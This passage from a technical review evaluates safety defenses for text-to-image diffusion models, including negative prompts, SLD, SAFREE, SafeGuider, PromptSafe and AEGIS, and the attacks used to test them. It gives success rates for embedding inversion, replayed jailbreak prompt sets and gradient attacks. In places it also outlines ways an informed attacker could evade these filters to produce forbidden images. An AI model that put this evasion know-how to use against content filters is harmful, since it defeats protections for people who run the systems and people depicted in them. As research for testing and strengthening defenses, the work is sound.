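| Chain saw | 68.6 | 4.0 | 82.8 | 0.8 | 86.6 |
| Church | 79.6 | 25.4 | 78.4 | 20.6 | 72.0 |
| English springer (a dog) | 93.6 | 27.0 | 90.4 | 24.6 | 96.4 |
| French horn | 99.3 | 62.4 | 99.0 | 17.0 | 97.6 |
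| Garbage truck | 83.2 | 39.4 | 84.6 | 19.8 | 94.8 |
| Gas pump | 76.6 | 18.0 | 79.6 | 12.8 | 75.6 |
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 60.2 | 98.8 |
| Parachute | 96.2 | 32.8 | 77.2 | 52.8 | 95.8 |
| Tench (a fish) | 79.6 | 27.6 | 72.6 | 20.6 | 75.4 |
| Average | 77.9 | 28.6 | 76.2 | 23.0 | 79.5 |

The attack raised average recognition from 28.6% to 76.2% under negative prompts and from 23.0% to 79.5% under SLD-Medium. The undefended model averaged 77.9%, so neither defense had much effect on this attacker. For some objects, such as the chain saw, recognition was higher under attack than on the undefended model, probably because a vector trained on photographs represents the object more clearly than the words do. A stricter comparison would have used learned vectors on the undefended model too. The cassette player contributes almost nothing to the result, since the classifier rarely recognized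 it even without a defense.

Both defenses also let many objects through before any attack. Under SLD-Medium, a prompt for a golf ball produced a recognizable one 60% of the time. Guidance collapse may explain some of the failures of negative prompts. When the prompt and the negative prompt name the same object, the model's predictions for the two are similar, and the sampler produces a weak version of that object. For a French horn, the weak version was recognizable in 62% of pictures.

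Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern with pictures of two film actors. A face detector recognized the actors in 90.9% of pictures generated without a defense. The attack raised recognition from 44.7% to 73.2% under negative prompts and from 5.0% to 72.3% under SLD-Medium. SLD blocked the actors far more often than negative prompts did when the prompt named them, but the two defenses performed almost equally against the informed attacker.

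### Why SLD-Max held out longest

The attack also overcame SLD's Weak setting and, in most cases, Strong. Max was the hardest defense to defeat. The evidence for this is a set of sample pictures in various artists' styles, without a recognition rate like those for Medium, so it isn't clear how much harder Max was.

Max's resistance may be partly due to the attack only approximating the safety term. Pham and colleagues observed that more graphics memory allowed a closer approximation, which counteracted SLD better. Checkpointing, which solved the same memory problem in attacks on diffusion purifiers, could make the approximation unnecessary.

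Max also changed the pictures, sometimes so much that they no longer showed what the prompt described. This makes its resistance harder to interpret, because a model that ignores its prompts will also ignore many attacks. Estimates of the damage differ. *Safe Latent Diffusion* found only a modest increase in FID, and people rated the Max pictures as equal or better in quality about 64% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that Max raised FID from 16.7 to 28.8. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which builds its method on SLD and also uses SLD as a baseline, found that SLD raised FID from 25.0 to 36.5. FID scores are only comparable within each paper, because they depend on how researchers choose and process the images.

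Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, attribute the problem to using one broad text to cover many kinds of harm. Weak guidance away from this mixture may leave the unwanted content in place, while strong guidance also removes harmless parts of the picture. They found that NudeNet and Q16 often classify meaningless noise as safe, so an attack success rate based on these detectors can make a defense look robust when it has only ruined the picture. The object test has the same problem because its classifier won't detect a golf ball in noise either.

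### Who could use this attack

Someone running Stable Diffusion at home doesn't need embedding inversion to get past negative prompts or Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), because they can leave out both as easily as the safety checker. Forbidding the attacker to change the weights doesn't prevent this, since neither defense is part of the weights. Against these two defenses, the attack makes sense only if somebody else runs the sampler.

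A website could offer a public model with SLD switched on and let visitors upload learned vectors for personalization. An attacker could download the same model, run the embedding inversion on their own computer and upload the resulting vector. A site that accepts only typed prompts would block this attack, because the learned vector usually has no equivalent in words.

Attackers can also use typed prompts. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) describes a search for prompts that get past a negative prompt. When the researchers added the prompts they had found to the negative prompt and repeated the search, the failure rate was noticeably lower. Repeating the search was a much better test of the expanded negative prompt than replaying the old prompts would have been.

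### Does a working embedding prove that the concept was there?

Pham and colleagues conclude more broadly from their results that the "erased" concepts were still in the models. Nobody had claimed that negative prompts or SLD removed them. These defenses leave the weights unchanged, and SLD relies on the model's representation of nudity to steer away from it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* advises against removing all such images from the training data for this reason. The attack shows that a suitable prompt vector can cancel the guidance, and this finding doesn't depend on any view of the model's memory.

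The conclusion matters for the weight-editing methods, whose developers did claim to remove concepts. An obvious objection is that textual inversion was designed to teach a model about things it had never seen, so the attack itself may have supplied the concept.

Pham and colleagues ran two control experiments to answer this. They first tried textual inversion on four film characters. Two of them, Sonic and Miles Morales, appear many times in LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. A search of LAION-5B found few images of Gwen Stacy and none of Spiderman 2099, and textual inversion worked much worse for these two characters. They then trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. Inversion was worse at producing a zero from the model trained without zeros.

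The digit experiment is the better control because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data, whereas for the film characters they could only search for similar images. Both of the rare characters also come from older comics, and a model that can draw Spider-Man has already learned most of what it needs to draw another version of him.

Both controls give the conclusion limited support. Pham and colleagues show sample pictures but report no success rates, and worse results don't show that success is impossible. The controls also used ordinary textual inversion on undefended models, so they don't show what the guidance-aware search, which produced the results for negative prompts and SLD, would do with an absent concept.

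Successful inversion does not necessarily show that a model has retained a concept from training. In the original work on textual inversion, Gal and colleagues reproduced a skull-shaped mug and other personal objects that the model was unlikely to have seen. The model could already draw mugs and skulls, and the learned vector specified how to combine them. Similarly, a model trained without otters might combine features of beavers, seals and wet fur into something that a classifier labels an otter. The learned vector would show that the model can draw otters given a precise enough description, which is a weaker claim than that it has retained the concept from training. That ability is still a problem for a developer who wants no pictures of otters.

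The search itself can add only as much information as the numbers it chooses can hold. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the vector for one word has 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 1.5 kilobytes, as much as a page of plain text. That is enough for a detailed description but not for a set of photographs.

Other attacks search for the starting noise instead, which has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed image. *TINA* (2026) ran this search on models with edited weights and called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the same work, reports that the search could produce a recognizable version of the target image even with a network of random weights, which had learned nothing. It concludes that resemblance alone is not enough evidence, and adds a check that penalizes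 denoising paths unlike those of a normal diffusion model. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) had already approached the problem by assessing how likely the model was to draw the recovered noise at random.

A text vector can carry much less information about a picture into the model, so the random-network result doesn't refute Pham and colleagues. But the result does show how misleading an inversion test can be without a control. The digit experiment could be repeated with a larger model trained on everything except, say, French horns. A 99% success rate on the defended model would be strong evidence of retained knowledge if the guidance-aware search produced recognizable horns from this control 5% of the time, but very weak evidence if it did so 80% of the time.

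## SAFREE and the replay of old attack prompts

Negative prompts and SLD change the guidance but not the text embedding. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed SAFREE, a defense that works mainly on the embedding. It needs no training, only a list of words for the unwanted concept. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts from 83.1% to 11.4%. But the Ring-A-Bell method is older than SAFREE and was not designed to evade it. Another team later generated new prompts with the same method and measured a 77% success rate against SAFREE.

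### How SAFREE changes a prompt

The developer starts with $K$ words or phrases for the unwanted concept. The text encoder turns each one into a vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix $C$. Every weighted sum of the columns belongs to the unwanted subspace, which is a line for one word and a plane for two unrelated words. The matrix

$$P_C = C\,(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$$

projects any vector onto the nearest point of that subspace. Multiplying a vector by $I - P_C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, leaves only the part at right angles to it.

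SAFREE then looks for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that tie the prompt to the concept. It leaves out one token $i$ at a time, averages the embeddings of the others to get $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures how far this average lies from the subspace:

$$d_i = \big\|(I - P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\big\|_2$$

If the rest of the prompt lies further from the concept without a token, that token was pulling the prompt toward it. SAFREE flags a token when its $d_i$ is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens. It replaces each flagged token's embedding $p$ with

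$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_{\mathcal I}\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

and keeps the other tokens as they were. $P_{\mathcal I}$ projects onto the space spanned by the leave-one-out averages, which keeps the new vector similar to the rest of the prompt. Because this projection comes second, it can put back a little of what the first one removed.

Suppose a developer wants no watercolors, and embeddings have only two numbers. The listed word "watercolor" has the vector (3, 4), so

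$$P_C = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A user types "watercolor otter". For this prompt, the encoder gives "watercolor" the vector (4, 4) and "otter" the vector (4, −2). SAFREE flags "watercolor" but not "otter", because removing "watercolor" leaves a vector 4.4 away from the unwanted line, while removing "otter" leaves one only 0.8 away. The projection of (4, 4) onto the line is (3.36, 4.48), and subtracting it leaves (0.64, −0.48). $P_{\mathcal I}$ changes nothing here because the two averages span the whole plane. The image model receives (0.64, −0.48) in place of "watercolor" and the original vector for "otter", and should draw an otter in some other style.

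SAFREE doesn't use the changed embedding throughout. It compares the original and projected embeddings by their cosine similarity and computes

$$t' = \frac{10}{1 + e^{-(1-\cos(p,\,p_{\text{proj}}))}} .$$

SAFREE uses the changed embedding for steps up to $t'$, rounded to a whole number, and the user's original embedding for later steps. If the projection hardly changes the direction of the embedding, $t'$ is 5. If the original and projected embeddings are at right angles, $t'$ is about 7. SAFREE therefore normally uses the changed embedding for only five to seven steps, although image models of this kind often take 50 or more. Yoon and colleagues rely on earlier findings that some steps contribute much more to unwanted content than others. They call SAFREE "adaptive" because the filtering strength depends on the input.

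The last part of SAFREE acts on the denoising network's internal features. A Fourier transform separates them into low frequencies, which carry the layout, color and overall style, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. SAFREE computes the features with both the original and the changed embedding, and damps some of the low frequencies in the second version. According to the paper's text, these are the ones that are weaker than with the original prompt, but its formula damps the ones that are stronger.

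### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced nudity. Yoon and colleagues follow an earlier paper's scoring procedure but don't name the detector or give its threshold.

| Prompt set | No defense | SLD-Max | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1 | 57.0 | 11.4 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7 | 47.9 | 28.2 |
| P4D | 98.7 | 74.2 | 38.4 |
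| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7 | 83.7 | 58.5 |

SAFREE did better than SLD's strongest setting on every prompt set, but more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still worked. Most of the protection came from the token projection, which by itself reduced P4D's success rate to 41.7%, compared with 38.4% for the complete defense. A cruder version that replaced the flagged tokens with empty ones did slightly worse on P4D, at 43.0%, but better than the complete defense on MMA-Diffusion, at 51.2%.

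At 100 denoising steps, an image took 9.85 seconds with SAFREE and 9.82 with SLD-Max. It took 6.78 seconds with UCE, which edits the weights beforehand and adds no work during generation, so SAFREE adds about 45% to the generation time. On ordinary captions, SAFREE changed the pictures less than SLD-Max did. The FID from the undefended model's pictures was 36.35 for SAFREE and 50.51 for SLD-Max. SAFREE's CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell only from 31.3 to 31.1.

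Yoon and colleagues also tried to remove Van Gogh's style. They showed the generated images to GPT-4o and asked it to choose the artist from five names. For prompts that requested a Van Gogh, it chose him 95% of the time without a defense and 35% with SAFREE. Guessing would give 20%. Its accuracy for the other artists fell from 95% to 85%, so SAFREE also altered styles it should have left alone. None of the prompts was written to evade the defense.

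### Where the attack prompts came from

I2P consists of prompts written by ordinary users. The other four sets come from attacks published before SAFREE, so the searches that produced their prompts could not have targeted it. Yoon and colleagues do not describe a new search against a model protected by SAFREE.

In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) built attack prompts without a target image model, using only a text encoder such as CLIP's. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included the concept, such as "a river with an otter" and "a river with a rock" for otters. For each pair, they subtracted the embedding of the prompt without the concept from the embedding of the prompt with it, then averaged the differences. Adding this average to the embedding of another prompt gives an embedding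 that represents the same scene with the concept in it. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, then searches for a string of tokens whose embedding is close to that one.

P4D, the attack from *Prompting4Debugging*, targets a specific defended model and, according to Hsu and colleagues, requires white-box access to it. It searches for a prompt that makes this model predict the same noise as an undefended model does for the forbidden request. P4D is therefore adaptive against whichever defense is running during the search, but its saved prompts are a static attack set when replayed against SAFREE.

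Yoon and colleagues don't say which models MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk targeted. The UnlearnDiffAtk prompts succeeded 69.7% of the time on the undefended model, but 76.1% on ESD and 86.6% on CA, two models with edited weights. The search may have run on edited models, which would explain the higher rates, although the edits themselves might also have made nudity more likely.

### What the replayed prompts can show

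High success rates are the most informative results here. An attacker who only copies prompts from the MMA-Diffusion list gets a forbidden image 58.5% of the time, and one who also knows how SAFREE works can do at least as well.

A low attack success rate is harder to interpret. SAFREE may have removed the concept, or it may only have disturbed a prompt that worked only under the conditions it was optimized for. Optimized prompts can lose much of their effect on a new model even without a defense. P4D's success rate was 98.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 70.9% on the newer SDXL, and MMA-Diffusion's was 95.7% and 50.1%, though SDXL may also be less likely to generate nudity. A useful control would be to change the same tokens by the same amount in a random direction. If the P4D prompts then failed almost as often, SAFREE's choice of direction would explain little of the drop in attack success.

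Ring-A-Bell is a particularly favorable test for SAFREE because its search moves a prompt's CLIP embedding toward the concept, and SAFREE looks for tokens that have this effect. Yoon and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell prompts lie closer to the nudity subspace than ordinary captions do. An attacker who knew about SAFREE would instead look for prompts that produce the concept while staying far from the subspace.

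SAFREE's rule for flagging tokens suggests one way to do this. The rule compares each token with the others, so it may miss a meaning spread evenly over the whole prompt. Suppose someone describes a watercolor by its pale washes, soft edges and rough paper, and every word moves the prompt equally toward "watercolor". Leaving out any one word then gives the same distance, so no distance is 1% above the average and the prompt goes through unchanged. Real prompts spread their meaning less evenly, but Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that much more implicit prompts, or prompts that lead the model to the concept step by step, can still get past SAFREE.

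An attacker with the weights could also search through the whole defended pipeline, as Pham and colleagues did for negative prompts and SLD. The flagging rule and the rounded step count change abruptly and produce shattered gradients, but BPDA's smooth approximation is the obvious remedy.

### Why later tests of SAFREE disagree

In *AEGIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own defense with 16 others, including SAFREE at its default settings. Two other papers from 2026 also retested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows success rates for nudity, in percent.

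| Test | Ring-A-Bell, no defense | Ring-A-Bell, SAFREE | MMA-Diffusion, no defense | MMA-Diffusion, SAFREE | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 83.1 | 11.4 | 95.7 | 58.5 | Not stated |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 79.7 | 27.8 | 96.2 | 60.1 | NudeNet score above 0.6 |
| Kil and colleagues | 50.6 | 11.4 | 63.8 | 20.2 | "Full" violation, as judged by a vision-language model |
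| Huang and colleagues | 94 | 77 | 73 | 38 | NudeNet score above 0.5, with a long list of body parts |

SAFREE helped against MMA-Diffusion in all four tests. Against Ring-A-Bell, it prevented 86% of otherwise successful attacks in the original test but only 18% in the test by Huang and colleagues.

The detector may explain part of this gap. Huang and colleagues also count exposed feet, armpits, bellies and male chests, so a picture of a barefoot person in ordinary clothes counts as a success for the attacker. If SAFREE turns a nude into someone in swimwear, their detector will probably still flag the picture. But a longer list of body parts should raise the rates on both prompt sets, and Huang and colleagues measured lower rates on MMA-Diffusion than Yoon and colleagues did, both with and without SAFREE.

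The prompts probably matter more. Kil and colleagues used 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, as did *Decoupled Safety Control*, which describes them as a curated subset from earlier work on training-free defenses. Huang and colleagues generated new prompts with the Ring-A-Bell method, starting from 95 I2P prompts. Their set was harder for other defenses too. ESD and three other methods, one of them at two strengths, appear in both their comparison and the original one by Yoon and colleagues. The Ring-A-Bell rates for these methods were 19 to 43 percentage points higher in the later test, while SAFREE's was 66 points higher. SAFREE also went from doing much better than UCE in the original test (11.4% against 33.1%) to doing worse in the later one (77% against 68%).

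The original 11.4% is therefore a poor guide to how SAFREE performs against the Ring-A-Bell method in general. The 77% is not an adaptive result either, since the method needs only a text encoder and Huang and colleagues used it in its original form. Scoring both sets of prompts with both detectors would show how much of the gap comes from the prompts and how much from the detectors.

Chance accounts for some of the smaller differences. With 79 prompts and one image per prompt, a rate of 27.8% means 22 successes, and the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points.

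The scoring by Kil and colleagues measures something different, because their judge also has a category for pictures that no longer show the requested subject. Only 5.1% of SAFREE's Ring-A-Bell pictures fell into it, so SAFREE didn't get its low rate by ruining the images. RECE, which edits the weights, would have looked perfect if only full violations were counted, since it had none on the same prompts, but 45.6% of its pictures had lost the subject.

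Huang and colleagues also tested prompts that avoid the forbidden words. A language model replaced each unsafe word with a harmless description of something that looks similar, much as "an orange ball with black seams" could stand for a basketball. SAFREE reduced the success rate of these prompts from 98% to 44% for nudity and from 65% to 8% for violent images. The nudity result supports Yoon and colleagues' warning about implicit prompts, although SAFREE still blocked more than half of those prompts.

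### Training-free successors in 2026

Tan, Wang and Wang (2026), in *DTVI*, object to changing individual tokens because a text encoder mixes information between positions, so an unwanted meaning can end up in the vectors of apparently harmless words. Their defense changes the embedding of the whole prompt, then suppresses unwanted features in the denoising network's cross-attention layers. It does this for every prompt, because a defense that first has to detect a harmful prompt gives no protection when it misses one.

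They measured how much each part reduced the number of unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. For P4D's prompts, the reduction was 27% with the embedding change alone, 69% with the cross-attention part alone, and 87% with both. This suggests changing the text embedding may not be enough, though their embedding change differs from SAFREE's and they didn't include SAFREE in the comparison.

Tan and colleagues took most of their attack prompts from public collections. They produced one set themselves by rerunning an attack called SneakyPrompt, but don't say whether their defense was active while it ran. If it wasn't, those prompts are new but not adaptive. The limitations they acknowledge are that the defense adds computing time, changes harmless prompts unnecessarily, and has been tried only on still images.

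Kil and colleagues replace the single list of unwanted words with packs of examples, sorted into narrower types and paired with safe alternatives. For an unwanted art style, a pack might pair "watercolor" with "photograph". The defense steers only the parts of the picture where it detects a match. The rate of full violations was 2.5% on Ring-A-Bell and 2.6% on P4D, compared with 11.4% and 21.2% for SAFREE. The difference was smaller on MMA-Diffusion, at 15.4% compared with 20.2%. The main comparison again uses existing prompt sets. Kil and colleagues name one limitation, the work of building and calibrating a pack for each new concept.

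*Decoupled Safety Control* adds a controller to SAFREE or SLD. At each denoising step, the controller chooses whether to suppress the unwanted content, suppress it while protecting the harmless part of the prompt, or add nothing. With SAFREE, it reduced the attack success rate from 27.8% to 2.5% on Ring-A-Bell and from 60.1% to 16.7% on MMA-Diffusion, and added 0.16 seconds per image. Five doctoral students who did not know which method produced each picture rated 13.1% of the MMA-Diffusion pictures unsafe, so the improvement doesn't depend on NudeNet.

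The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 14.5% to 19.0% for the MMA-Diffusion result. The interval reflects the uncertainty from having only 1,000 prompts of that kind, and it doesn't account for an attacker who searches for new prompts with the controller running. *Decoupled Safety Control* acknowledges that released prompt sets don't represent every setting where people might use the defense, and that people may still find ways around it.

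## Image defenses tested by their own authors against informed attackers

The tests of SAFREE and its successors mostly replayed old prompts. The teams behind three other image defenses, SafeGuider, PromptSafe and AEGIS, also designed attacks against their own work. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two attacks clearly weakened its defense. *SafeGuider* reports that its attacks succeeded at most 1.84% of the time, and Huang and colleagues report a rate near zero for AEGIS. These two low figures are weaker evidence than they look, because neither team ran an attack that searched the whole defended process for a way to produce a forbidden picture. SafeGuider's figure also excludes every picture made from a prompt that the defense had rewritten.

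### How SafeGuider classifies and rewrites prompts

CLIP's text encoder puts an end token after the last word of a prompt. This token's embedding works as a summary, because it takes in information from all the words. SafeGuider passes its 768 numbers to a small neural network, the recognizer, which returns a safety score $p$ between 0 and 1. The developers collected 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 attack prompts, 2,000 of them from MMA-Diffusion, and trained the recognizer on about 80% of the total. They used the loss

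$$L = -\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{\text{harmless}} \log p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{\text{attack}} \log(1-p_i),$$

where $N_h$ and $N_a$ are the numbers of harmless and attack prompts. The loss is low when harmless prompts score near 1 and attack prompts near 0.

A prompt with a safety score above 0.5 goes to the image model unchanged. Otherwise, SafeGuider looks for tokens to delete by removing each one in turn to see how the score changes. It then tries combinations, keeping the six best candidates at each of up to 25 stages. The shortened prompt should have a safety score of at least 0.8, and its end-token embedding should have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original. If a developer wants no watercolors, "watercolor otter on a riverbank" might become "otter on a riverbank", and the user gets a picture instead of a refusal.

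The recognizer flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary captions. It missed at most 5.48% of the prompts in any of nine attack collections.

### The attacks on SafeGuider

The attacker in this test had the model's weights and full knowledge of the defense. The researchers started from P4D's nudity prompts, tried to get them past the recognizer, and used NudeNet to check the resulting pictures. Only 0.46% of the unmodified prompts both passed and produced an explicit picture.

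Adding up to nine extra end tokens, a trick borrowed from attacks on language models, made no difference. A gradient search adapted from MMA-Diffusion did slightly better. It minimized

$$L_{\text{attack}} = (1-\delta)\,L_{\text{content}} + \delta\,L_{\text{evasion}},$$

where $L_{\text{content}}$ rewards an embedding that resembles a forbidden request and $L_{\text{evasion}}$ rewards a safe score from the recognizer. When the search aimed only at evasion ($\delta = 1$), 7.34% of the prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those produced explicit pictures, for a combined rate of 0.98%. The highest rate, 1.84%, came from equal weights. These percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, so the search apparently raised the number of successes from one to four.

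The researchers also took the finished embedding of a forbidden prompt and replaced the end token's vector with one from a harmless prompt. This got past the recognizer. They dismissed the attack because no typed prompt produces such an embedding, which is a good reason for a website that accepts only text. But the recognizer uses only one of the 77 vectors that the denoising network uses, so an attacker who could submit an embedding directly might well get the forbidden picture. The researchers don't report what pictures the attack made.

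### PromptSafe and its toxicity gate

PromptSafe puts a learned vector $v^*$ in front of the prompt's embedding. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as safe ones with a similar meaning, and kept 572 pairs. For each pair, the denoising network predicts the noise for the harmful prompt ($\epsilon^m$), for the safe rewrite ($\epsilon^s$), and for the harmful prompt with $v^*$ in front ($\tilde\epsilon^m$). Training then adjusts $v^*$ to reduce

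$$L_{\text{tri}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \max(0,\; M + d_s - d_m),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, and $d_s$ and $d_m$ are the squared distances from $\tilde\epsilon^m$ to $\epsilon^s$ and to $\epsilon^m$. This loss reaches zero once the prediction with $v^*$ is closer to the safe prediction than to the harmful one by a margin $M$ in squared distance. Another term penalizes any change that $v^*$ makes to the prediction for the safe rewrite:

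$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda L_{\text{tri}} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\tilde\epsilon_i^s - \epsilon_i^s\|^2$$

The full defense uses four such vectors, for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. A separate classifier, the gate, estimates how toxic the prompt is on a scale from 0 to 1, and PromptSafe multiplies the learned vector by this score $\gamma$:

$$v' = \gamma\, v^*$$

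If $v^*$ is (2, −1) and the gate returns 0.99, the image model receives (1.98, −0.99). If the gate returns 0.07 for a harmless prompt, the model receives (0.14, −0.07), which should barely affect the picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, PromptSafe reduced the average share of unsafe pictures across the four categories from 38.19% to 2.36%, as measured by the UD checker, an image classifier.

Jing and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defense and the ability to interfere with it. One attack used 20 steps of PGD to disturb the noise predictions by at most 0.3 while the developer was training $v^*$. The share of unsafe pictures rose from 6.25% to 9.13%. (The tests used a version trained for 500 steps, which may be why the share started above 2.36%.) An ordinary user can't carry out this attack because it requires access to the developer's training run.

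The attack on the gate is more relevant to a deployed system. It used PGD to alter the text embedding that the gate receives and make the gate misclassify the prompt. The gate's accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 99.13% to 69.63%, its average score for them fell from 0.99 to 0.59, and the share of unsafe pictures rose to 11.00%. For harmless prompts, the average toxicity score rose from 0.07 to 0.34, and the pictures matched the captions less well.

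The abstract of *PromptSafe* still describes the defense as resilient to adaptive attacks. The 11% is far below the undefended average, but it reflects how far this particular attack moved the gate. The attack was designed only to make the gate wrong, and it left an average of 59% of the protective vector in place. At a gate score of 0 the vector disappears, and the model should produce unsafe pictures about as often as it does without PromptSafe.

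### How AEGIS steers attention heads

An attention layer runs its computation several times in parallel, in units called attention heads that each have different weights. The layer adds up the heads' outputs, so a defense can change what one head contributes without changing the rest. Huang and colleagues looked for the heads that bring a forbidden concept into the image.

They first run an anchor prompt that plainly describes the concept, such as "a watercolor painting". For any other prompt, they measure the cosine similarity between each head's output and its output for the anchor. They then fit a logistic regression on these similarities to distinguish 60 unsafe prompts from 60 safe ones, with a penalty on coefficient size that pushes most coefficients to zero. In the analysis of violent images, about 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance.

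During generation, AEGIS changes the output $v$ of each selected head to

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \alpha\,\omega\,\|v\|\,\hat a, \qquad \omega = \min\!\Big(1,\; \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\Big)\Big).$$

Here $a$ is the head's output for the anchor, $\hat a$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the watercolor direction $\hat a$ is (1, 0) and the head's output is (3, 4), which has a length of 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. With the settings for nudity, $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the weight $\omega$ is 1 and AEGIS subtracts 6 × 5 = 30 from the first number, leaving (−27, 4). At these settings the weight is nearly all-or-nothing, although Huang and colleagues describe it as a gradual adjustment. AEGIS subtracts the full amount once the similarity reaches 0.01, and nothing when it is 0 or less.

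The choice of heads therefore matters a great deal. When the researchers applied the push to random heads, the success rate for nudity was 0% or 1% on every prompt set, but the pictures had collapsed and the detector counted them as safe. FID rose to 260, compared with 69 for the selected heads.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS reduced the nudity rate to between 1% and 9% on four sets of prompts that didn't target it. It was much less effective on the newer FLUX.1, where 48% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 40% of the prompts describing harmless look-alikes still succeeded. An attacker on FLUX.1 could therefore often succeed without knowing anything about the defense.

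### The attack on AEGIS

Huang and colleagues gave their attacker white-box access, including knowledge of the selected heads. The attack optimized a few token vectors at the end of the prompt. One loss term pushed the heads' outputs away from the anchor direction, and another pulled the modified prompt's embedding toward the original's. The researchers ran this optimization on a surrogate denoising process, then generated the images with AEGIS on.

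As Huang and colleagues gave evasion more weight, the selected heads responded less, but the embedding moved sharply away from the original prompt. The attack's success rate stayed near zero at every setting. They conclude that an attacker can avoid activating the heads but can't recover the forbidden content.

This objective doesn't reward producing a forbidden picture, though. The attack tries to stay near a prompt that AEGIS already blocks, but an attacker would accept any embedding that works, however distant. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in tests of classifier defenses, where an attack could improve its score without changing the label. In the experiment with random heads, a near-zero success rate could also come from ruined pictures. Huang and colleagues discuss the losses and the success rate, but not whether the pictures still showed anything recognizable.

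### The same questions for all three

The table leaves out the attack on PromptSafe's training, since no user could carry it out.

| | SafeGuider | PromptSafe's gate | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the optimized attack | Pass the recognizer and resemble a forbidden prompt | Make the gate misjudge the prompt | Avoid the anchor direction and stay near the original prompt |
| Optimized through the full defended process? | No | No | No, through a surrogate |
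| Methods tried | Three | One | One |
| Optimization steps | Not stated | Not stated separately | Not stated |
| Random restarts | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Direct control of embeddings | Tried, then dismissed | Yes, for the gate's input | Yes, for a few tokens |
| Detector | NudeNet | UD checker | Not restated; NudeNet in the main nudity tests |
| Result | At most 1.84% | 11.00%, up from 6.25% | Near zero |

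Including the full process in the attacker's search can matter a great deal. Pham and colleagues beat negative prompts and SLD only after they included the safety guidance in their search. An equivalent attack on AEGIS would apply its steering at every denoising step and reward images that match the forbidden picture.

It would also help if Huang and colleagues ran their attack against SLD-Medium as a control, since an informed attacker is known to beat that defense. If the attack failed there too, its near-zero success rate against AEGIS would be little evidence that AEGIS is robust.

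### Do evasion and forbidden content conflict?

*SafeGuider* attributes the attack's low success rate to a conflict between evading the recognizer and producing the intended image. A prompt has to carry the meaning "watercolor" to produce a watercolor, and the recognizer is built to detect that meaning. A prompt that evades it has therefore lost the meaning needed to produce the image. The experiment fits this explanation, since optimizing for evasion alone got more prompts through but mostly produced harmless pictures. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with AEGIS.

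This is the best argument that the low rates would survive a stronger attack, and it would be correct for a perfect recognizer. But a real recognizer measures something that only correlates with the concept. SafeGuider's uses 768 of the 59,136 numbers that the denoising network receives, so the same safety score can go with many different pictures. The test may also have created some of the conflict, because it defined content as resemblance to a forbidden request in the text embedding, which the recognizer also uses. A search that judged content by the picture would have had more freedom.

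Prompts that describe harmless look-alikes provide some evidence against a strict conflict. When Huang and colleagues ran such prompts through SafeGuider, 37% produced pictures that their detector flagged for nudity, even though the prompts weren't designed to attack SafeGuider. SafeGuider may have recognized some of these prompts as unsafe but failed to make them safe, so 37% may not be the share that evaded the recognizer.

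The weighted sum is another possible reason for the failed attacks. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) studied image classifiers protected by a detector, where an attacker must fool both. It found that minimizing a weighted sum often goes much further than necessary on one goal while failing at the other. A weight that works at the end of a search may also be wrong at the beginning, so trying several fixed weights, as the SafeGuider team did, may not solve the problem.

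Their alternative works on one goal at a time. The attack follows the classifier's gradient until the label is wrong, then switches to the detector's gradient, and switches back if the label becomes correct again. To avoid undoing earlier progress, it can also remove the part of each step that affects the other goal. If $g_1$ is the direction that improves the current goal and $g_2$ the direction that improves the other, the attack moves along

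$$g_1^{\perp} = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2 .$$

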